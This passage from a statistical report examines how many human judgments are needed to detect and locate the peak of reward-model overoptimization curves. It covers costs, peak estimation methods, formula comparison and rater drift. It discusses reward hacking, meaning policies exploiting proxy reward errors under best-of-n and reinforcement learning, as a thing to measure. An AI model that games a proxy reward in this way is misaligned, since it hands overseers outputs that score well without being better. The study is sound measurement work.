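Only the last row favours MT-Bench. The margins are smaller there, but with 15 pairs they are very uncertain (the 95% interval for the 10th percentile is 0.007 to 0.230).

Lee also reports that preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on the Arena as on MT-Bench. But a given pair of models almost never received two Arena votes on the same prompt, so the Arena figure includes the noise of single votes. MT-Bench has several judgments per question, and averaging them would lower the measured variation even if the prompts were no more consistent. This comparison therefore doesn't establish that curated prompts help, though they may well do so.

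The lack of repeated prompts also weakens Lee's check for dependence between judgments. Allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the Arena standard errors, but this was inevitable because more than 99.9% of the prompt groups contained a single vote. The check also does not account for dependence between votes from the same user.

Lee found small margins outside chat as well. They made up 14.2% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a set of image preferences, and 41% in BigCodeArena, where people judge working code. Both analyses include comparisons with as few as ten decisive judgments. With ten, the standard error is about 16 points, so a small observed margin is weak evidence that the true margin is small.

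### Dividing judgments among types of prompt

Some prompts might reveal a difference between policies more clearly than others, so a study could concentrate its judgments on them. Lee proves a theorem about the limits of this strategy. Suppose prompts of type i make up a share w_i of the total, have a margin of δ_i and receive N_i of the B available judgments. Those judgments provide information about a difference roughly in proportion to N_i δ_i². The theorem holds the average of δ_i² across prompts fixed but does not specify which types the difference comes from.

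In the worst case, the whole difference lies in the type with the fewest judgments relative to its share, which is the type with the smallest N_i/w_i. The N_i add up to B and the shares add up to 1, so the smallest ratio is at most B, and it equals B only when every type receives judgments in proportion to its share. Therefore, no other allocation can improve on the worst case of proportional allocation by more than a constant factor.

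The worst case may be too pessimistic. Lee shows that if a few types account for most of the difference, researchers can do better by using a small part of the budget to screen all the types and spending the rest on those with the largest margins. Lee tested this by resampling existing votes and found no average improvement on the Arena. On MT-Bench, average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still close to the 5% expected when there is no difference to find.

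The theorem covers tests for a difference on any type of prompt, even when gains on some types cancel losses on others. An overoptimization curve plots the average. Screening is risky for estimating that average, because prompts chosen for their large margins would overstate the average fall. Proportional allocation is still close to the best choice, because the most precise allocation gives type i judgments in proportion to w_i times the standard deviation of a judgment of that type, which is about 0.5 for every type with a small margin.

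### Prices

In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) paid $1,060 for 3,180 pairwise judgments, about $0.33 each. Each of the 106 participants completed 30 trials. In each trial, they heard a piano recording and chose which of two computer-made versions matched it better. The total covers participants' pay but not recruitment or the researchers' time. Comparing two long written answers could easily take longer than one of these trials and cost more.

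Simpler tasks can be far cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* budgets $0.004 per rating, about 1/80 of the price of a listening judgment, but its raters did not have to choose between two responses.

Expert judgments cost more because experts earn more and often need longer. An expert who earns $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each comparison costs $5 per judgment. That rate is an assumption, not a published price. The table shows the cost of the number of judgments given by the sample-size rule at both prices.

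| Margin | Judgments | At $0.33 each | At $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 263 | $90 | $1,300 |
| 0.05 | 1,050 | $350 | $5,300 |
| 0.02 | 6,570 | $2,200 | $33,000 |
| 0.01 | 26,300 | $8,800 | $131,000 |

These costs are for one direct comparison. Comparing through a baseline costs about four times as much. In the running example, detecting the fall by n = 1,000 would cost about $18,000 at the crowd price and $270,000 at the expert price. Detecting it at n = 60,000 would cost about $340 at the crowd price and $5,100 at the expert price. If each participant made 30 judgments, the comparison at n = 1,000 would need about 1,800 participants.

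Rater pay understates the cost of the comparison at 60,000 draws, because a computer also has to generate and score 60,000 responses for every prompt. With a new prompt for each judgment, that comes to about 61 million responses, versus 54 million for the comparison at 1,000 draws. At the speed of the small models that Coste and colleagues used, the 61 million responses would take about 3,400 hours on A100 chips.

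Expensive prompts make repeated ratings worthwhile again. If raters do not differ, the cheapest number of ratings per prompt is

√[(cost per prompt / cost per judgment) × (V_rest / V_prompt)]

Suppose an hour on an A100 costs $2, a judgment costs $0.33 and the variance components are the hypothetical ones above. At n = 1,000, a prompt costs about $0.11 to prepare, and the best design collects one judgment per prompt. At n = 60,000, a prompt costs about $6.70 to prepare, and the best design collects nine judgments per prompt. The study would need about 300 prompts and 2,700 judgments, and would cost about $2,900 in total. With only one judgment per prompt, the same comparison would cost about $7,200.

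## How precisely can the peak be located?

The curve is flat at its peak, so raters may be unable to tell neighbouring checkpoints apart, in which case their judgments can't show which one is the peak.

### How flat the top of the curve is

Suppose a best-of-n policy stops at 1 + h times the peak distance, so that h is the miss as a fraction of d. Putting d = (1 + h)·a/(2b) into the formula d(a − bd) gives

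gain = (1 − h²) × peak gain

A miss of 20% in either direction therefore loses 4% of the gain. The reinforcement learning formula gives

gain = (1 + h)(1 − log(1 + h)) × peak gain

and the loss is about h²/2 when h is small. Overshooting by 20% loses 1.9% of the gain and undershooting by 20% loses 2.1%.

In the running example the peak gain is 15 percentage points, so missing the peak distance by 20% lowers the win rate by 0.6 points. By the sample-size rule, detecting that loss takes about 73,000 direct judgments. The distances 20% below and above the peak correspond to 34 and about 860 draws, and every number of draws between them gives a win rate within 0.6 points of the best. On a reinforcement learning curve of the same height, the same miss would lower the win rate by only about 0.3 points, which takes about four times as many judgments to detect.

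### The peak as a ratio of two estimates

Fitting a curve through all the checkpoints makes better use of the ratings than comparing neighbours, because distant checkpoints also help to place the peak. The fit produces estimates of a and b, and the estimated peak is a/(2b). Its approximate standard error is

(a/2b) × √(V_a/a² + V_b/b² − 2C/(ab))

where V_a and V_b are the variances of the two estimates and C is their covariance. This equals the standard error of the slope at the peak divided by 2b, so a gently curving line has a poorly located peak.

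The approximation fails when b could be close to zero, as Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains. Fieller's method, which dates from the 1930s and 1940s, handles this case. If the peak is at distance D, the slope there, a − 2bD, must be zero. The method keeps every D at which the estimated slope is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(a − 2bD)² ≤ 1.96² × (V_a − 4DC + 4D²V_b)

The table shows the results of both methods for a hypothetical study that compares the starting policy with policies that use 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 draws. The calculations assume that judgments are independent and that the estimated coefficients equal the true ones in the running example, where the peak is at d = 2.

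| Judgments per checkpoint | b divided by its standard error | Approximate 95% interval for the peak | Fieller's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.8 | 0.93 to 3.07 | Above 1.47, with no upper limit |
| 500 | 2.9 | 1.32 to 2.68 | 1.59 to 4.03 |
| 2,000 | 5.8 | 1.66 to 2.34 | 1.74 to 2.51 |

With 500 judgments per checkpoint, Fieller's interval for the peak runs from about 33 draws to about 30 million. Even with 2,000 per checkpoint (10,000 in total), it runs from 56 to 1,450.

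With 200 judgments per checkpoint, b is less than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The ratings are then compatible with a straight line, which has no peak, and with curves that peak at any distance beyond 1.47. (Strictly, Fieller's set also includes distances below −14.5, which correspond to curves that bend upward and have no meaning as peaks.)

Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) illustrate the method geometrically in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*. The estimates are a point on a plot, with b on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical axis, and an ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty. The line from the origin to the point has slope a/b, which is twice the peak distance. The slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse are the ends of the interval for a/b. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, where b is zero, one of the lines between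 them is vertical and the ratio has no limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, the data don't rule out any ratio.

Franz warns that if researchers report a peak only when its confidence interval is finite, the true confidence level of the reported intervals can be arbitrarily low. Researchers may be tempted to do this because an infinite interval looks like a failed analysis. The true confidence level can also be arbitrarily low for any method that always returns a finite interval, including the approximate standard error.

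For reinforcement learning, the peak is at a distance of e^(a/b − 1), so researchers can find Fieller's interval for a/b and apply this formula to its endpoints. Because of the exponential, an error of 0.5 in a/b changes the peak distance by a factor of about 1.6 and the KL divergence by a factor of about 2.7.

### The best-scoring checkpoint

A simpler method is to call the checkpoint with the highest score the peak. Gao and colleagues marked the highest gold score on their reinforcement learning curves for two policy sizes. This is reasonable when a model can score enough responses to make the noise small, but risky with a few hundred human judgments.

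If eight equally good checkpoints each receive 500 independent judgments, each estimated win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of the eight estimates is on average 1.42 standard errors too high, or about 3 percentage points. If all eight checkpoints really won 65% of comparisons, the best-scoring one would appear to win about 68%. Each checkpoint would be equally likely to score best, so the position of the highest score would not be evidence of a peak there.

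This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain overoptimization, since best-of-n tends to select responses whose proxy scores are too high. Similarly, choosing the checkpoint with the best human ratings tends to select one whose ratings are too high.

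The bias can also make quality appear to decline when it doesn't. In the example with eight equal checkpoints, the last checkpoint would score about three points below the winner on average. Even when the checkpoints do differ, their measured order is unreliable. In the running example, with 500 judgments per policy, the policy with 1,024 draws would outscore the slightly better one with 256 draws about 42% of the time.

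Collecting fresh judgments for the winner on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its win rate. This only corrects the estimated height of the peak, and the winner may still be the wrong checkpoint. A fitted curve depends less on chance error at any one checkpoint, but researchers have to assume a formula for it.

### Testing for a rise followed by a fall

Researchers need evidence that a peak exists before they try to locate it. A common approach is to fit a quadratic curve and check that the coefficient of the squared term (b in the best-of-n formula) differs significantly from zero. A significant result shows only that the slope is decreasing, so the curve may still be rising at the last checkpoint.

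Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test. For an overoptimization curve, it requires the slope to be significantly positive at the shortest distance studied and significantly negative at the longest:

a − 2b·d_min > 0 and a − 2b·d_max < 0

Each of the two conditions must pass its own one-sided test at the 5% level. This is equivalent to requiring that Fieller's 90% interval for the peak lie entirely within the range of the data.

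The stricter test can weaken a result considerably. In the 2007 working paper, Lind and Mehlum reanalysed data on income and inequality from 29 countries. The squared term was 2.89 standard errors from zero, but the slope at the high-income end was only 1.85 standard errors below zero, giving a p-value of about 0.03.

The difference is larger in the running example. With 500 judgments at each of the five checkpoints, b is 2.9 standard errors above zero, for a p-value of about 0.004. The slope at 1,024 draws is only 0.9 standard errors below zero, for a p-value of 0.19. The study would need about 5,500 judgments per checkpoint, or 27,000 in total, to have a 90% chance of passing the test. RDocumentation's *utest* (2025) describes an R package for the test. The package also covers generalized linear models, which suit judgments recorded as 0 or 1.

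Simonsohn (2017) objects in *Two-lines* that this test is valid only if the true curve is quadratic. He found that, under realistic conditions, the test can falsely detect a peak every time when the true curve is logarithmic and therefore never stops rising. This matters for overoptimization because the obvious alternative to a decline is a plateau.

Fitting the best-of-n formula can give a peak even when the true win rate never falls. Suppose the true margin is 0.15(1 − e^(−2d)), so that the win rate rises from 62.0% with 4 draws to 64.9% with 1,024 and then levels off. Fitting the formula to the same five checkpoints gives a peak at d = 1.86, or about 86 draws. With 1,000 judgments per checkpoint, the Lind–Mehlum test would wrongly find a decline about 63% of the time. With the 5,500 needed to detect the real decline in the running example, it would make this error almost every time.

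The fitted curve turns down at large distances because of the steep rise at small ones. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found the same pattern in a study reporting that workers who used AI moderately were the most creative. About 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale of AI use, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% were near the top. The decline at the top disappeared when he left out the workers near the bottom.

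Simonsohn's alternative, which *Two Lines* (2018) presents in full, fits one straight line to the low values of the predictor and another to the high values. The test detects an inverted U if the first line rises and the second falls, both with statistically significant slopes. The lines don't have to meet, because each estimates only the average slope in its own range. An algorithm sets the break between them to increase the statistical power of the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In the creativity study, the two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81.

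The test needs standard errors that allow for unequal noise. Simonsohn added this requirement after a reader built a case in which the original version had a false-positive rate of about 20%. Unequal noise is likely on a human-rated curve if checkpoints have different numbers of judgments and the analysis uses a single win rate per checkpoint.

Dropping the quadratic assumption increases the number of judgments needed. In the running example, showing that the line through the checkpoints at 256 and 1,024 draws slopes downward would mean detecting a difference of 0.6 points, which would take more than 100,000 judgments at each checkpoint. Checkpoints further past the peak would require far fewer judgments.

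Both tests also look for a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This is too general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score falls between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 otherwise. The average is then 0.21 with one draw, 0.05 with ten, 0.25 with 140 and 0.01 with 1,000, so it falls, rises and falls again. The conclusion does hold if true reward turns at most once as the proxy score increases, for example if answers improve up to some score and then get worse.

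### When an error in the peak matters

A developer choosing where to stop does not need to locate a flat peak precisely. In the running example, stopping anywhere from 34 to 860 draws loses at most 0.6 points, and 34 draws take less than a quarter of the computing of the 147 at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues note that developers who have only preference data can still find a good setting with an ordinary search over the available ones. The developer does need to be roughly in the right region, since going to twice the peak distance loses the whole gain under the best-of-n formula.

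Testing a scaling law requires locating peaks precisely, because the law predicts where they occur. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If researchers checked this with the best-of-n design above and 10,000 human judgments per policy, each peak would have a standard error of about 0.17 in d. The study would have 90% power only if the peaks were about 0.8 apart in d, for example at 4 and about 7.8 nats. Failing to find a difference would therefore be weak evidence that the peaks coincide.

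### Mean reward and win rate can peak in different places

The mean gold score of a synthetic study and the win rate of a human one can peak at different distances even if raters agree perfectly with the gold model. Khalaf and colleagues show that the best number of draws, n, satisfies

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward of a response at position u in the proxy's ranking. Replacing that reward with the response's probability of winning a comparison changes r(u), and usually changes the solution as well.

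A few very bad responses can make the mean score peak before the win rate does. Suppose every response from an early checkpoint has a true score of 0.6. At a later checkpoint, 95% of responses score 1 and the other 5% score −10. The mean score falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Against a baseline response that scores 0, the logistic preference formula gives a win rate that rises from 64.6% to 69.5%, because a very bad response can lose only one comparison, however low it scores. Researchers should therefore convert the gold model's scores into win rates against the same baseline before comparing a synthetic curve with a human one.

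## Can human ratings tell one formula from another?

The best-of-n and reinforcement learning formulas both describe a rise followed by a fall, and differ mainly in how steep the fall is. In the running example, telling them apart would take about 10,000 to 100,000 human judgments, depending on which checkpoints the researchers choose.

The choice of formula matters when researchers extrapolate. Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of periodically training a new reward model on fresh feedback. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than after a single round. Under the same assumptions, the best-of-n formula gives an increase of b·d²(1 − 1/k). For two curves with the same peak, covering the peak distance in four rounds instead of one would multiply the gain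 in gold score by 2.4 under the reinforcement learning formula and by 1.75 under the best-of-n formula.

### How Gao and colleagues chose the formulas

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by experimenting with the curves from all their proxy sizes and amounts of training data, not by deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new scores well. This is good evidence for the formula, because they could not have adjusted it to fit data they had not yet collected.

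The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers also fitted this formula to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they chose it after seeing the full curves.

They would have preferred a formula with a finite slope at the origin, and tried two:

- d(a − b log(1 + d)) has a finite slope, but its predictions at larger distances were substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would add a third coefficient.
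- d(a − b d^γ) also needs a third coefficient, γ, and the best fits had small values of γ.

When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the power law is close to d[(a − b) − bγ log d], which is the reinforcement learning formula with different coefficients. When γ is 1, the power law is the best-of-n formula. Both formulas therefore belong to one family, and telling them apart means estimating γ.

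Gao and colleagues also tried and failed to find a formula for the proxy scores. The best-of-n proxy scores looked linear when plotted against d, but a straight line fitted them poorly. They mention visually similar overoptimization curves in the WebGPT setting, but this is only weak support for the formulas there, because a curve can look like a formula's and still fit it poorly.

### The gap between the curves

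The table compares the two formulas when they have the same peak. The last two columns apply them to the running example.

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Peak gain retained, best-of-n formula | Peak gain retained, reinforcement learning formula | Draws needed | Gap in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 77% | 4 | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 147 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 95% | 98% | 1,000 | 0.4 points |
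| 1.5 | 75% | 89% | 22,000 | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 0% | 61% | 24 million | 9.2 points |

The curves are easiest to tell apart far past the peak, but best-of-n needs a very large number of draws to get there. The number of draws grows roughly as e^(d²), where d is the distance, so going from 1.5 to 2 times the peak distance takes about 1,100 times as many draws. Reinforcement learning can reach large distances with more training steps, but its checkpoints cannot test the best-of-n formula.

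These gaps also assume that both formulas have the correct peak. In practice researchers would fit both formulas to the same ratings, and fitting the wrong formula's coefficients would remove much of the difference. The next table covers the case where the reinforcement learning formula is the wrong one. Fitting it by least squares to the running example's exact win rates at the first five checkpoints gives a margin of d(0.115 − 0.061 log d).

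| n | True win rate (best-of-n formula) | Fitted reinforcement learning formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| 16 | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| 64 | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| 256 | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| 1,024 | 64.3% | 64.8% |
| 60,000 (not used in the fit) | 59.9% | 64.2% |

The formulas differ by at most 0.7 points within the fitted range. But the wrong one puts the peak at about 1,000 draws instead of 147, and its prediction at 60,000 draws is 4.3 points too high.

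### How many judgments would separate them

With 500 judgments per checkpoint, the standard error of each win rate is about three times the largest misfit within the fitted range. The correct formula would fit better than the wrong one only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 12,600 judgments at each of the five checkpoints.

Rejecting the wrong formula at the 5% level is harder. One suitable test adds a d² term to the reinforcement learning formula and checks whether the fit improves significantly. This test needs about 20,000 judgments per checkpoint, or 100,000 in total, for 90% power, whereas showing that the curve bends at all takes only about 620 per checkpoint. Estimating γ directly would also take many judgments. With 500 per checkpoint, the standard error would be about 2.2, while the two formulas' values of γ differ by only 1.

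An advance prediction like Gao and colleagues' would also be less convincing with human ratings. Suppose researchers collect 2,000 judgments at each of the five checkpoints and use them to predict the win rate at 60,000 draws. The prediction has a standard error of about 2.5 points under the best-of-n formula and 1.8 points under the other. The two predictions are only 4.3 points apart, so even a perfect measurement at 60,000 draws might not tell the formulas apart.

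Choosing the checkpoints more carefully reduces the cost. A standard way to distinguish two models is to choose the measurements that leave the largest misfit after the rival model is fitted as closely as possible. For a rival with two coefficients, this puts all the judgments at three checkpoints. Ratings at the two nearer checkpoints largely fix the rival's coefficients, and ratings at the farthest show the error in its prediction. The table gives the totals for 90% power.

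| Checkpoints (n) | Share of judgments at each | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 | Equal | 102,000 |
| The same five and 60,000 | Equal | 25,000 |
| 2, 31 and 1,024 | 38%, 42% and 20% | 35,000 |
| 2, 148 and 60,000 | 42%, 39% and 19% | 11,000 |

The design with the fewest judgments still needs a lot of computing. About 2,050 of its judgments are at 60,000 draws. With a new prompt for each, the policy would have to write 123 million responses, which would take about 6,900 hours on A100 chips at the speed that Coste and colleagues reported. Having only three checkpoints also makes it hard to discover that both formulas are wrong.

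For a three-checkpoint design, the total number of judgments needed is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of the farthest distance and to the square of b. The coefficient a has no effect, since both formulas contain the term a·d. Gao and colleagues found that b is larger for small proxies, so testing those would take fewer judgments. If a weaker proxy produced the same peak win rate at half the distance, after about six draws, its b would be four times as large, and the design with 2, 31 and 1,024 draws would need only about 2,200 judgments. The result might not hold for the larger proxies that developers use.

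### How the win-rate scale bends a curve

Gold scores have no fixed upper limit, but a win rate cannot exceed 100%. A curve can therefore flatten on the win-rate scale even if nothing is wrong with the proxy.

If a proxy ranks responses exactly as raters do, and the raters never make mistakes, the best of n draws beats a single new draw from the starting policy with probability n/(n + 1). That is 80% with four draws, 94.1% with 16 and 99.9% with 1,024. Fitting the best-of-n formula to these win rates at the same five checkpoints as before gives a peak at about 285 draws, although the true win rate never falls.

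The win-rate scale can also make one formula resemble the other. Suppose the quality score follows the best-of-n formula exactly and the win rate peaks at 90%. Measured by win rate, the policy would have 76% of its peak margin at 0.4 times the peak distance and 85% at 1.5 times, close to the 77% and 89% that the reinforcement learning formula predicts. With a peak of 65%, as in the running example, this distortion is at most about 0.2 points at any of the checkpoints above.

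Researchers can convert a win rate p into a score difference with log[p/(1 − p)]. This recovers the original curve only if a single score describes each policy, as the logistic preference formula assumes. For the perfect proxy, the conversion gives log n, which bends upward when plotted against d. A formula can therefore fit the win rates or the converted scores but not both, so researchers should choose the scale before collecting ratings.

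### Other possible shapes

Rejecting one formula doesn't confirm the other, because the true curve may follow neither. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact curves for proxies that make errors in known places. It assumes that training finds the best possible policy under a KL penalty, and that the quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under these assumptions, the location of the errors affects the win rate but not the KL divergence. A proxy that misjudges the best responses gives an acceptable win rate at small KL divergences but a very poor one at larger ones. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly soon comes close to the best achievable win rate.

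The same idea applies to best-of-n. If a proxy ranks the better half of responses in exactly reverse order, the win rate rises to 65.6% with three or four draws, falls to 55.9% with 16 and 50.1% with 1,024, and then levels off. Both formulas instead predict that quality will drop below that of the starting policy and keep falling.

At very small distances, many shapes are nearly identical. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived an approximation for the gain from gentle optimization. They start with a fixed set of responses and gradually give more weight to those with higher proxy scores. In this report's notation, the gain is approximately

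A·d + B·d²

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula when B is negative. But it is the first terms of a series expansion, so many smooth curves would look like this near the origin. Choi and colleagues caution that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off, not that it will eventually decline.

They tested the approximation on existing human ratings up to 0.1 nats, where their estimates of the curvature were often uncertain. Using cubic or spline curves instead changed the average prediction error by at most 0.00002 rating units. Even best-of-2 is beyond the tested range, at 0.19 nats, so close agreement within that range is weak evidence about the formula near a peak. The approximation has a finite slope at the origin, which supports the doubts of Gao and colleagues about the reinforcement learning formula in that region.

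### Do the coefficients follow a trend?

The synthetic results are useful partly because they connect curves for different reward models. In the best-of-n experiments, the coefficients a and b followed approximately logarithmic trends as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so Gao and colleagues could predict the highest gold score for a given proxy size. They left out two smaller proxies that were barely better than chance and did not fit the trend. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of training data.

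Testing these trends with human raters requires a separate curve for each proxy size. Suppose b falls from 0.05 for the smallest proxy to 0.025 for the largest. With the five checkpoints from 4 to 1,024 draws, detecting this difference with 90% power takes about 2,800 judgments per checkpoint, or 28,000 for the two curves. Two sizes are too few to show whether the trend is logarithmic. With five sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, detecting a steady decline takes about 56,000 judgments, and distinguishing a logarithmic trend from a similar one would take more.

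A study needs so many judgments largely because the ratings don't separate a from b well. In the five-checkpoint design, the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.98, so a study that overestimates the initial slope (a) will usually overestimate the curvature (b) too. If researchers already knew a, they could estimate b equally well with about 1/23 as many judgments. Human studies of reinforcement learning could save judgments by using one value of a for every proxy size, as in the synthetic experiments, but they would then rely on a synthetic result they had not tested. This wouldn't work for best-of-n, because both a and b changed with proxy size in those experiments.

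A close fit to a small set of models can be misleading. Raychev and colleagues fitted their highest gold ratings with a formula based on policy size, reward model size and the type of reward model. The formula had six coefficients, was fitted to 16 configurations and explained 95% of the variation. With that many coefficients and configurations, a formula would explain about a third of the variation in pure noise, on average. The fitted formula's typical error was 51 Elo points, which would change the win rate between evenly matched policies by about 7 percentage points. That is larger than any gap in the fitted curves above. Raychev and colleagues describe the fit as a summary of their data, not a universal law.

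They also chose not to use their earlier fits of quality against KL divergence as evidence, because they could not fully reconstruct how the saved KL values had been processed, and some were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Even with excellent ratings, a human study could likewise fail to identify the formula if it records the distances badly.

### A weaker claim about the shape

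Researchers can test whether a curve has a single peak without choosing a formula. According to the theorem by Khalaf and colleagues discussed in the previous section, the best-of-n curve changes direction at most once. They say its shape depends on whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy score at each end of the proxy's scale.

The theorem fails for some rewards because its proof applies a result about averaging a fixed function to a function that changes with n. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a related argument that avoids this problem. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at position u in the proxy's ranking. Increasing the number of draws from n to n + 1 changes the average quality by

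∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) moves towards the highest-scoring responses as n grows. *Whether or Where?* uses a property of these weights called total positivity to show that averaging cannot create extra turning points. So if quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls, the best-of-n curve can have at most one peak.

With this condition, two comparisons can place the peak within a range. In the running example, about 900 direct judgments would show that 147 draws beat 4, and about 1,000 more would show that 147 draws beat 60,000. The peak must then lie between 4 and 60,000 draws, whatever the formula. The total of about 1,900 judgments is roughly a sixth of what the smallest formula test above needs, although each comparison has a 10% chance of missing a real difference.

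The condition on Q is harder to check. Raters could judge ordinary responses from different parts of the proxy's ranking, but with 60,000 draws, about 95% of the selected responses come from the top 0.005% of that ranking. A random sample of a few thousand responses would probably contain none from that range.

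## How can raters change the shape of the curve?

The calculations so far have treated raters as a source of random noise around the true win rate. Raters can also err consistently in one direction, and if the size of that error changes along the curve, it moves the peak. A simple model separates the two kinds of error:

observed margin = true margin(d) + bias(d, time, expertise, minutes) + random error

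The bias can depend on how far the policy has moved (d), when in the study the rating takes place, how much the rater knows about the subject, and how long the rater spends. Collecting more judgments reduces the random error but not the bias.

### How a small bias moves the peak

Suppose raters are increasingly impressed by features that don't make responses better, so that the bias grows by 0.03 for every unit of d. In the running example, the observed margin becomes

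d(0.15 − 0.0375d) + 0.03d = d(0.18 − 0.0375d)

The observed peak is at 0.18/0.075 = 2.4, which corresponds to 5.76 nats instead of 4, or about 860 draws instead of 147. The biased curve still follows the best-of-n formula exactly, so a good fit would not reveal the bias. The table gives calculated win rates.

| n | True win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| 147 | 65.0% | 71.0% |
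| 1,000 | 64.3% | 71.6% |
| 60,000 | 59.9% | 69.4% |

A developer who stopped at the observed peak would lose only 0.6 points, because the true curve is nearly flat there. The bias does more harm by making the decline harder to detect. Between 147 and 60,000 draws, the true win rate falls by 5.1 points but the observed win rate falls by only 1.6, so detecting the fall takes about 10,500 direct judgments instead of 1,000. If the bias were 0.044 per unit of d, raters would find the policies at 147 and 60,000 draws equally good.

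Rater bias moves the peak of the curve only if the bias changes with d. If raters overrated every optimized checkpoint by the same amount, the curve would be too high but would peak in the right place. In the running example, each 0.01 of slope in the bias moves the peak by 0.13 in d. A negative slope, which could arise if raters tire of a repetitive style, moves the peak to a smaller d.

Random error can also change the shape if its amount varies between checkpoints. When raters guess on the same share of judgments at every checkpoint, every margin shrinks in proportion and the peak stays where it is. But suppose raters judge the checkpoints in order and are guessing a fifth of the time when they reach 1,024 draws. The win rate there would appear to be 61.4% instead of 64.3%, and a real decline of 0.7 points from the peak would look like 3.6 points.

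### Do raters drift?

Stiennon and colleagues use the term "labeler drift" for a gradual shift in labellers' criteria as new people join and existing ones gain practice. Drift distorts a curve most easily when researchers collect ratings during training, because raters then see the checkpoints in order of distance. If d grows by 0.3 a week and raters become 0.9 points a week more favourable to the optimized policy, the drift adds the same bias of 0.03 per unit of d.

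Some evidence suggests that raters tire over hours and over successive batches. The annotators for *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), who looked for arguments with unstated premises in tweets, consistently reported that their capacity and quality dropped after two hours. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked how often its three annotators gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, a trend that was clear for two of the three annotators. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the batches where runs of five or more became common.

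Longer runs of the same label are weak evidence of inattention on their own, because a less even mix of texts also produces them. Three equally common labels in random order give an average run length of 1.5. If one label accounts for 60% of the texts and the others for 20% each, the average is 1.8. Agreement fell at the same time, which makes fatigue more plausible.

Individual raters can get better and worse within one session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images in sequence. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one worker improved over the first trials, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. This worker still passed the attention checks, so these can miss gradual drift. The worker is one of three examples that the researchers chose because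 they drifted, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

Individual raters can drift without changing the average. *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021) reports on 37 people who followed written directions, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The researchers wondered whether people would learn to correct the errors over time. Apart from a few outliers, performance stayed flat. An overoptimization curve depends on the average rater, so individual changes that cancel out have little effect on it.

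Educational testing has a longer record, since examiners have to mark essays consistently over days or weeks. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, cite two studies from that field, Congdon and McQueen (2000) and Myford and Wolfe (2009), for the finding that a rater's severity drifts. However, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, cite research that found few large rater effects in the big, well-trained pools that testing companies use. They warn that the temporary workers who rate AI systems may be fewer, less trained and less motivated.

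Rater turnover can have a larger effect than gradual drift. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent conducting job interviews between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings throughout, and a second joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. This hid nearly all of the improvement in the raw average, which rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjustment for the reviewers. The paper is preliminary and covers one firm. The mix of job candidates also changed during the study, so the adjusted trend may not be entirely due to the agent.

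A different kind of drift could occur if more raters start pasting both responses into a chatbot and submitting its choice as a study goes on. Suppose 20% of judgments come from a chatbot that makes the same errors as the proxy, so that its margin keeps rising as 0.15d. In the running example, the combined margin is then d(0.15 − 0.03d), which peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. With these hypothetical figures, a minority of raters moves the peak further than the bias in the table above.

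### Why comparing pairs removes only part of the drift

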